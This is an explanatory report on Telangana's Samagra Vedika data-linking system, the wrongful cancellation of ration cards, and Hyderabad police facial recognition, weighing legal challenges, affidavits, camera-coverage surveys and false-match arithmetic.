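G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, then the state's commissioner for electronic service delivery, gave a much fuller defence in answers to HuffPost India in 2020. He argued that the state was losing taxes and fees, that people with cars and land were claiming benefits meant for the poor, and that eligible people were missing out. He pointed out that the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment counts protecting revenue and preventing the waste of welfare funds among the state's legitimate aims.

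He was right about the aims, but Smitha Krishna Prasad, then of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University, Delhi, replied that a legitimate aim meets only one condition of the Puttaswamy test. The state also needs a law and must act proportionately. In his published answers, Rao named no law authorising the linking.

Rao said the state did not need residents' consent because it was only combining data that departments already held. The Puttaswamy test does not require consent if a valid law authorises the intrusion, but Rao's argument is weak if the state has neither. Prasad answered that a law allowing one department to collect data for one purpose does not allow other departments to use it for a different purpose. Combining records can also create information that nobody gave the state, such as the sportsperson's undeclared sibling.

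Rao's claim that there was "no profiling of persons in general" matters most for proportionality. He said the software linked records only when someone applied for a benefit or failed to pay what they owed. Such a limited system would be much easier to defend. But the official in the demonstration looked up a famous athlete, with no sign that the athlete had applied for a benefit or owed money, and Ranjan had boasted that the search would work with any name.

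Prasad went further and argued that processing the whole population's personal data could not be proportionate to these aims. That may be too strong, since the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar, which covers nearly everyone in India. But Parliament had passed a statute for Aadhaar with limits that judges could examine, and Telangana gave them nothing comparable.

Rao also said that only senior officials had access, that the system logged what they did, and that it followed data minimisation, which means using no more data than a task requires. Access logs are useful if someone independent reads them, but he mentioned no outside auditor. He also mentioned no way for residents to see or correct their profiles. Minimisation is hard to reconcile with a profile that ranges from exam details to vehicle ownership. Apar Gupta, then IFF's executive director, warned that without a strong data protection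 law, someone could sell the profiles to marketers or use them to manipulate people. He offered no evidence that this had happened in Telangana.

### The cancelled ration cards

The best evidence of actual harm is the cancellation of ration cards. Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to the Pulitzer Center. It first presented all of these as fraudulent claims. Masood challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court, which refused to hear his petition, and he then went to the Supreme Court.

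On 27 April 2022, Justices L. Nageswara Rao and B.R. Gavai ordered field verification of every ration card the state had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. They said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. Masood's lawyer had argued that cancelling cards by algorithm violated the Puttaswamy judgment. The reported order covers the cards but does not decide whether the state may run the database.

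During a year-long investigation, Al Jazeera's reporters interviewed more than a dozen officials, activists and excluded people, read bidding records, and visited three of the roughly ten families named in the petition. They confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three families. They also obtained the re-verification results up to July 2022, the latest available when they published.

| Stage | Number |
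|---|---|
| Cancelled cards covered by the order | About 1.9 million |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The approvals are 7.5% of the applications processed. If the rest succeeded at the same rate, about 37,000 families would get their cards back. The reporters took 7.5% as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection and contrasted it with the state's claim that it tagged a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases.

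These two figures measure different things and do not give an error rate for the software, but they establish that the state wrongly took food from thousands of families. The 7.5% covers only people who came forward, about a quarter of those who lost cards, and they may have had better claims than the rest. Some may have lost their cards for reasons unrelated to Samagra Vedika, since the Supreme Court noted that the state had used 17 parameters and the lawyer also complained of wrong Aadhaar entries. A refusal on re-verification also does not prove that the original cancellation was right. For example, officials refused Bee even after accepting that she had no car. Because a card covers a whole household, The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* understates the harm when it counts the victims as "over 15,000 people".

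Ranjan dismissed the reporters' concerns as "misgivings". He told Al Jazeera that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption", while Samagra Vedika was "transparent and accountable". He added that the state had bought it through an open tender, that departments had tested samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", and that field checks improved accuracy further.

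His point about corruption is fair, because an official who decides alone who gets cheap rice can ask for a bribe. But Maher Bee, another woman whose family the software had wrongly listed as owning a car, said she was buying diverted ration rice from dealers at about three times the subsidised price, and checking applicants' assets doesn't stop dealers from stealing grain. Ranjan's claim of transparency is much weaker. His own department had refused to release the source code or even the data formats, saying Posidex had "rights over" them, and he did not produce the departments' test results. As for field checks, Bismillah Bee said nobody had visited her home.

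### Amnesty's unfinished audit

Throughout 2023, Amnesty International worked on a test to measure errors in EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika runs. Its researchers planned to submit invented records containing a known number of true matches, count how many the software found, and check whom it wrongly rejected and whether some groups fared worse than others. Buying access cost too much, so they never ran the test. Posidex did not respond to Amnesty's findings before publication.

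Amnesty International therefore has no error rate of its own, and its evidence of harm comes from Al Jazeera's reporting, so the two are not independent confirmations. Even a completed test would not have revealed the state's own settings. The study's main contribution is its argument that a government paying for fraud detection wants to see fraud, which encourages it to set a low threshold and accept more false matches. In a presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later, which fits the argument but does not prove that anyone lowered a threshold. The state's claim that the software "never misses the right match" does not show that false matches are rare, because software that matched everyone with everyone would also never miss a right match.

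### From Samagra Vedika to the unified card

The Congress party had wanted the system investigated before it won power in December 2023. By January 2024, the new government was using it to issue ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

In December 2025, The Wire reported in *Telangana Ex-SIB Chief Surrenders in Phone Tapping Case* that it had examined 659 pages of official correspondence from 2016 to 2023. In the correspondence, officials described merging data from over 30 departments into a "Golden Record" for every resident, which further undermines Rao's denial of general profiling. In 2017, Hyderabad's police commissioner requested access for "Efficiency in Law Enforcement". In January 2019, the Adilabad district administration was matching voter cards to welfare recipients. The Wire sees a political dimension in this,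 though officials could also have used the cards simply to identify people.

In late May 2026 Chief Minister Revanth Reddy ordered a "unified card" for every resident, listing all the benefits that person receives. He wanted officials to collect data on every individual and family and link it with health profiles and the state's 2024 caste survey. News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create "one stop multi purpose Unified Card"* (2026) reported that AI would then track beneficiaries and "eliminate human interface" in welfare. Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* reported that he said the aim was to get benefits to the poor and assess how well each scheme works. The plan to link health profiles abandons the restraint that Ranjan described in 2019.

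In one of Reddy's examples, a new death certificate would go straight to the pension database so that officials could stop the payments, which would prevent waste. But if software matches the certificate by name, the death of a Syed Hyder Ali could end the pension of a living Syed Ali. "Human interface" might refer only to the clerk who expects a bribe, or also to the official who could notice the mistake.

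IFF and ASEEM wrote to Reddy in July asking him to suspend the plan, as South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) reported. They want the legislature to debate any such database, with a published assessment of its privacy effects. They also want the state to audit Samagra Vedika and stop using it until a law governs it, restore wrongly cancelled benefits, and have a person review every case before refusing anyone. They propose that each department keep its own data instead of using a central database. That would reduce the privacy risk considerably, but a department that asks another whether an applicant owns a car would still have to match the applicant to the right person's records.

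The letter's central legal point, that compulsory profiling of everyone needs a statute, is strong, but some of its other claims overreach. It treats the state ID number as something Reddy had ordered. Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026) reports that he had asked officials to explore it "if needed". The letter also cites the surveillance of judges and Reddy as examples of integrated databases being misused. Those allegations come from a police case about phone tapping, rest heavily on confessions made in custody, and have no demonstrated connection to Samagra Vedika.

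The government appears not to have answered the letter publicly. Later that July it created an electronic Family Register by government order rather than a new statute. The register gives each family an identification number and records its members, their relationships and their Aadhaar numbers, according to The Pioneer's *One family, one record* (2026). It holds much less than the proposed card, with no income, caste or health data, and its stated purpose is to help people prove who belongs to their family. Asaduddin Owaisi, who had opposed face matching at the polls, welcomed the register because poor voters can use its certificate to stay on the electoral roll. In August Reddy launched smart ration cards for 10.5 million families, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026). ASEEM had earlier asked for such cards instead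 of a general family card, according to The Siasat Daily's *Issue smart ration cards instead of digital family cards*.

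## Is police facial recognition lawful, and is it mass surveillance?

Welfare software checks people who have applied for state benefits, but the police can search for the face of anyone an officer stops and, since 2026, for faces in a crowd. A match can also give them much more information than a name, because the Hyderabad police have had access to Samagra Vedika, the state's linked database of residents, since 2016.

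### From a phone search to a command centre

M. Mahendar Reddy, then the state's police chief, launched the face search on 2 August 2018 as part of TSCOP, the police's mobile app. Officers could compare a suspect with several hundred thousand photographs in a few seconds, according to Business Standard's *Telangana police gets new tool to identify criminals* (2018). The photographs came from the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), a national police database of offenders and wanted or missing people. Deccan Herald reported that it also held press photographs of people under arrest, some of whom a court may later have acquitted.

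The app returns a ranked list of similar faces. The officer compares them by eye and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting. Reddy promised that the system would discard any photograph that had no match.

The Hindu reported that the Hyderabad police matched suspects' photographs in 287 cases in 2018, which helped them solve 19. Judging the facial recognition tool's accuracy would also require knowing how many searches officers ran and how many produced the wrong person.

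Researchers for Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad* collected videos of dozens of incidents between November 2019 and July 2021 in which Hyderabad police used tablets to photograph people in the street and refused to explain why. In some cases officers also demanded fingerprints. The videos don't show whether anyone then ran a face search, and Amnesty said only that the tablets might carry facial recognition software. In 2021 a police official repeated the promise to delete photographs that matched nothing, but MediaNama pointed out that the people photographed have no way to check.

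The state then built a 20-storey command centre in the Banjara Hills district for $75 million and opened it in August 2022. It can reportedly process pictures from up to 600,000 cameras at once. *Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions* (Jain, 2022) described a visit by the Associated Press. When someone reports a crime, the system can pull up footage from nearby cameras and use face matching to scan it for known criminals.

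The 600,000 figure is a capacity, not a count of cameras running face searches. C.V. Anand, then Hyderabad's police commissioner, told the Associated Press that the city had "several hundred" facial recognition cameras, out of nearly 700,000 cameras in and around it. An RTI reply listed only 10,597 cameras in the city, of which 4,402 were broken. The larger totals probably include cameras owned by shops and housing blocks.

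### What the 2021 camera map measured

While the command centre was under construction, Amnesty, IFF and Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, tried to measure how much of the city was already on camera. Volunteers recorded the outdoor cameras they could readily see in two neighbourhoods. Police documents showed that the force's cameras had a resolution of at least 2 megapixels, which the researchers took to mean a view of at least 30 metres. They then estimated how much of each area the cameras covered.

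| Neighbourhood | Area surveyed (m²) | Area in view (m²) | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kala Pathar | 988,124 | 530,864 | 53.7% |
| Kishan Bagh | 764,208 | 513,683 | 62.7% |

The second percentage looks like a mistake. Dividing the published areas gives 67.2%, so someone probably swapped two digits and understated the campaign's finding.

The estimates could be too high or too low. If the researchers drew a full circle around each camera, they overstated the area a fixed camera covers. But the volunteers must have missed any hidden cameras.

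Software also can't recognise everyone a camera can see. A 2-megapixel camera produces a picture about 1,920 pixels wide. With a 90-degree lens, that picture spans 60 metres of street at a distance of 30 metres, so a face 15 centimetres wide is about five pixels across, far too few for reliable matching. A narrower lens would show the face in more detail but cover less of the street.

A volunteer on the pavement also cannot tell whether a camera sends its pictures to the police or to a shop's recorder. The survey is good evidence that cameras were dense in two neighbourhoods, but not that anyone was matching faces there. Matt Mahmoudi, an Amnesty researcher, went well beyond that evidence when he said it was "almost impossible" to walk down a Hyderabad street without risking exposure to facial recognition.

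Amnesty International's November 2021 statement *India* called for a total ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of facial recognition "for mass surveillance purposes" by both governments and companies. The phrase "for mass surveillance purposes" leaves room for argument about whether the ban would cover a search for one suspect. IFF had earlier asked for a three-year moratorium, but by the time of this campaign it too wanted a ban on police use.

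Amnesty also asked five suppliers about their work in India and their human rights policies. Only Innefu Labs replied, saying that government customers did not have to follow a vendor's terms. NEC India did not reply. IFF's Panoptic Tracker lists NEC India's sister company as the Hyderabad police's technology partner in *Hyderabad Police*.

### Masood's photograph

On 19 May 2021, during the second wave of Covid-19, two police officers stopped S.Q. Masood near Shahran Market in Hyderabad. Masood is the activist who took the ration-card cancellations to the Supreme Court. By his account, the officers told him to remove his mask, he refused, and they photographed him with a tablet anyway. He asked why they wanted his mask off when other people were paying fines for not wearing one.

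Bar and Bench wrongly dated the incident to 2019 and The Siasat Daily to 2015, both before the pandemic. The Wire gave the correct month and year.

Masood told The Record that he expected a fine in the post. When none had come after a week, he sent the police commissioner a legal notice asking which law covered the photograph, whether the police had stored it, for how long, and who could see it. The police never answered, and he filed a case in the Telangana High Court that December. ID Tech Wire's *Indian Court Asks Police to Account for Facial Recognition Privacy Violations* gives the filing date as 31 May, which may be the date of the legal notice.

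The Internet Freedom Foundation helped draft the petition, according to its article *Telangana HC issues notice in challenge to FRT*. Masood argues that police facial recognition has no basis in law, is unnecessary and disproportionate, and lacks safeguards. He wants the state to stop using it for law enforcement. According to Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court*, the petition also argues that benefits to policing could not make up for the lack of a legal basis, and that the police have yet to prove those benefits.

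On 3 January 2022, Chief Justice Satish Chandra Sharma and Justice Abhinand Kumar Shavili issued notice to the state, requiring it to respond without deciding who was right. The case was still pending a year later, according to South First's *How Hyderabad Police justified facial recognition surveillance* (2023), and the court appears not to have ruled since.

Masood's one real difficulty with the facts is that he knows an officer photographed him, but not whether software compared his face with anything. Only the police could confirm that, and they ignored his questions.

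### What Anand told the court

Anand replied for the police in an affidavit that the tool is lawful, that it is a standalone system with no link to the city's CCTV, and that the police do not use it covertly.

He relied on three statutes to argue that it was lawful. Section 149 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a code Parliament has since replaced, required police to prevent cognizable offences, for which they can arrest without a warrant. The Identification of Prisoners Act of 1920 allowed them to take the details of people serving more than a year in prison. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 widened those powers.

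The two identification laws are a reasonable basis for holding convicts' photographs but a poor one for photographing a passer-by to search those records. Masood was neither a convict nor under arrest, and Parliament passed the 2022 Act after the police had stopped him. The remaining legal basis is section 149, which sets out a general duty to prevent crime and has no rules about faces. It has the same weakness under the Puttaswamy test as the general power over elections used for the Kompally trial.

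Anand also cited *Sadhan Haldar*, in which the Delhi High Court accepted face matching to trace missing children. That precedent helps the police with this one use. In July 2026, police in Cyberabad, the commissionerate next to Hyderabad's, planned to use a face-matching app called Darpan for this purpose, according to The Siasat Daily's *Muskan-12 launched in Cyberabad to trace missing children* (2026). Masood's case is different because he was an adult who had refused, whereas a missing child needs help and may be unable to ask for it.

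Anand called the alleged link to CCTV false, according to The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC*. But MediaNama, which reviewed the affidavit, noted that investigators can match CCTV images against the face database in "specific cases". The police may therefore have been right that the two systems had no permanent connection, but they could still use them together. The description "standalone" is misleading because the command centre can scan nearby footage for known criminals.

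Anand denied that the police used the tool "covertly and non-consensually". The street photographs were not covert, since an officer was openly holding up a tablet. But if Masood refused, it is hard to accept that the police had his consent. People also cannot consent to a face search if the officer won't explain what the photograph is for.

According to the affidavit, officers search only for people who move "under suspicious circumstances" or who are suspected of a crime or likely to be involved in one. That last category could include almost anyone whose appearance an officer dislikes. Anand defended the mask checks as routine work by the Mirchowk police station, which booked 44 people for breaking Covid rules. He said Masood was not one of them. That weakens the suggestion that the police photographed Masood to fine him, but it also leaves no obvious reason for photographing him.

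Anand said that, as safeguards, only authorised officers can access the database and the system automatically logs who uses it. He also said the system cannot automatically trace the public's movements. The logs might show whether anyone searched for Masood's face, but Anand mentioned no outside body that reads them.

Srinivas Kodali, the researcher who complained about the voter photographs, told South First that police use the searches mainly on poor people, Muslims and Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable). He said an officer might check a driver's face but not that of the passenger who employs him. His claim is plausible when officers choose whom to stop, though he gave no figures. The police could test it by publishing the number of searches in each neighbourhood.

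On 21 December 2022, Anand told reporters that the Hyderabad police did not use facial recognition at all because "it amounts to human rights violation". This contradicts his affidavit. He may have meant only the automatic scanning of crowds, but his remark, as reported, was not limited to that.

### Telling the public first

At Davos in 2022, K.T. Rama Rao, then the state's IT minister, had said that governments must tell the public before they use facial recognition, a higher standard than the affidavit set. The police did not report to his department, but they worked for the same state government.

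Authorities in Telangana had fallen short of that standard before he spoke. Polling stations in Kompally displayed no notices about the 2020 face-matching trial. The officers in Amnesty's videos refused to explain themselves, and Masood could not find out what had happened to his photograph even with a lawyer's letter.

The police announce new tools to the press, as they did in 2018 and 2026. This is better than secrecy, but a person at a particular procession can't learn from these announcements whether a camera there is comparing faces, which list it uses, or how to challenge a mistake.

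### Cameras in the crowd

In August 2026, V.C. Sajjanar, by then Hyderabad's police commissioner, announced command vehicles that would count the people in a crowd and identify offenders by their faces. He said that rallies, religious processions and protests attract "unsocial elements", and that the system would immediately pick them out among thousands of people (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*).

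Within days, the police used a similar method at the Lal Darwaza Bonalu, a Hindu festival. On 9 and 10 August they put up facial recognition cameras there "linked to the criminal database", according to Telangana Today's *Facial recognition helps Hyderabad Police identify eight offenders during Bonalu* (2026). They detained 116 people as suspicious, and the software helped them identify eight people with criminal records. No one reported a theft over the two days.

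The police can fairly call that a good result for festival-goers, though extra officers and 116 detentions, rather than the cameras, may explain it. A criminal record is not a reason to detain someone who is watching a procession. Masood made this point in 2023, arguing that a man out on bail is free to walk around the city.

Festival cameras of this kind are hard to reconcile with the affidavit. Anand had described a separate tool that officers use on someone they already suspect, but finding listed offenders in a crowd requires scanning the face of everyone who passes. This is mass surveillance in the ordinary sense, even if the system deletes every face that doesn't match. It doesn't prove mass tracking, which would mean keeping a record of where each person goes.

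The affidavit may have been accurate when Anand signed it. But the police's main privacy argument was that they used the tool narrowly, and they have since abandoned that limit without any new law. Most duties in the DPDP Act will not apply to such police work even after those duties take effect in 2027.

Use at protests is the most worrying, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay home. Sajjanar named offenders, not demonstrators, as the targets. But the same camera could search for demonstrators if someone added their photographs to the list, and the police have published no rule against that. Kodali has claimed that police photograph everyone at protests and make arrests three to six months later.

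Sajjanar said that the police had used advanced crowd-monitoring technology for the first time at the Ganesh festival in September (Farooq, *Ganesh Festivities Conclude Peacefully; Preparations for 2027 Begin Immediately*, 2026). That could mean head counts without face matching. By late November, Mahesh Bhagwat was commissioner and was to decide on a pilot of an "AI-powered" police station at Panjagutta, due in early December (Deccan Chronicle, *Hyderabad Police Stations To Turn Smart With Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

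Delhi police identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records at the Jantar Mantar protest site, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026). Kava and Karunakaran reported in *Explained* that a petition against that surveillance was before the Delhi High Court in July 2026.

### Searching 980,000 faces

On 28 October 2026 Anand, now the state's police chief, launched a new facial recognition app for officers in the field. It searches more than 980,000 photographs and returns a match in about 15 seconds, according to Mithun MK's *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app*. The police want to use it to identify suspects, missing people and dead bodies.

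They have not made public whose photographs these are. If the app still draws on CCTNS, the file holds photographs of offenders, people under arrest, wanted people and missing people. Daily Dot earlier put the number of repeat offenders and ex-convicts in TSCOP at just over 160,000. The new file is about six times as large, so it may well include many people who have never been convicted.

The size of the file also affects innocent people who are not in it. At one wrong match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of 980,000 photographs produces about ten innocent candidates on average. If the person in front of the officer is in the file and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. To average one innocent candidate every ten searches, the police would need an error rate of about one in ten million.

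These error rates are assumptions, because the police have not published actual ones. A demonstration in January 2022 suggests that wrong candidates are common. An official scanned a female reporter's face, and the app offered five possible matches from the criminal database, three of them men. An officer would reject the men at once, but people of the same sex and age are harder to rule out because the software picked them for looking like the person scanned.

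Scanning a crowd produces more false alarms. If 10,000 people walk past a camera that checks them against a short list of 1,000 offenders, the system makes ten million comparisons and, at the same error rate, raises about 100 false alarms. If ten people on the list are there and the camera spots them all, roughly nine in ten alarms are still wrong. The police identified only eight people at Bonalu, so they may have used a stricter threshold or a shorter list, but they did not report how many alarms proved false.

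The Telugu newspaper Andhrajyothy, reporting on the new app in November 2026, said that a face match alone cannot establish guilt and that police must confirm it with other evidence. This rule is sound for a trial but gives less protection to someone in the street, whom an officer may detain and question while looking for that evidence.
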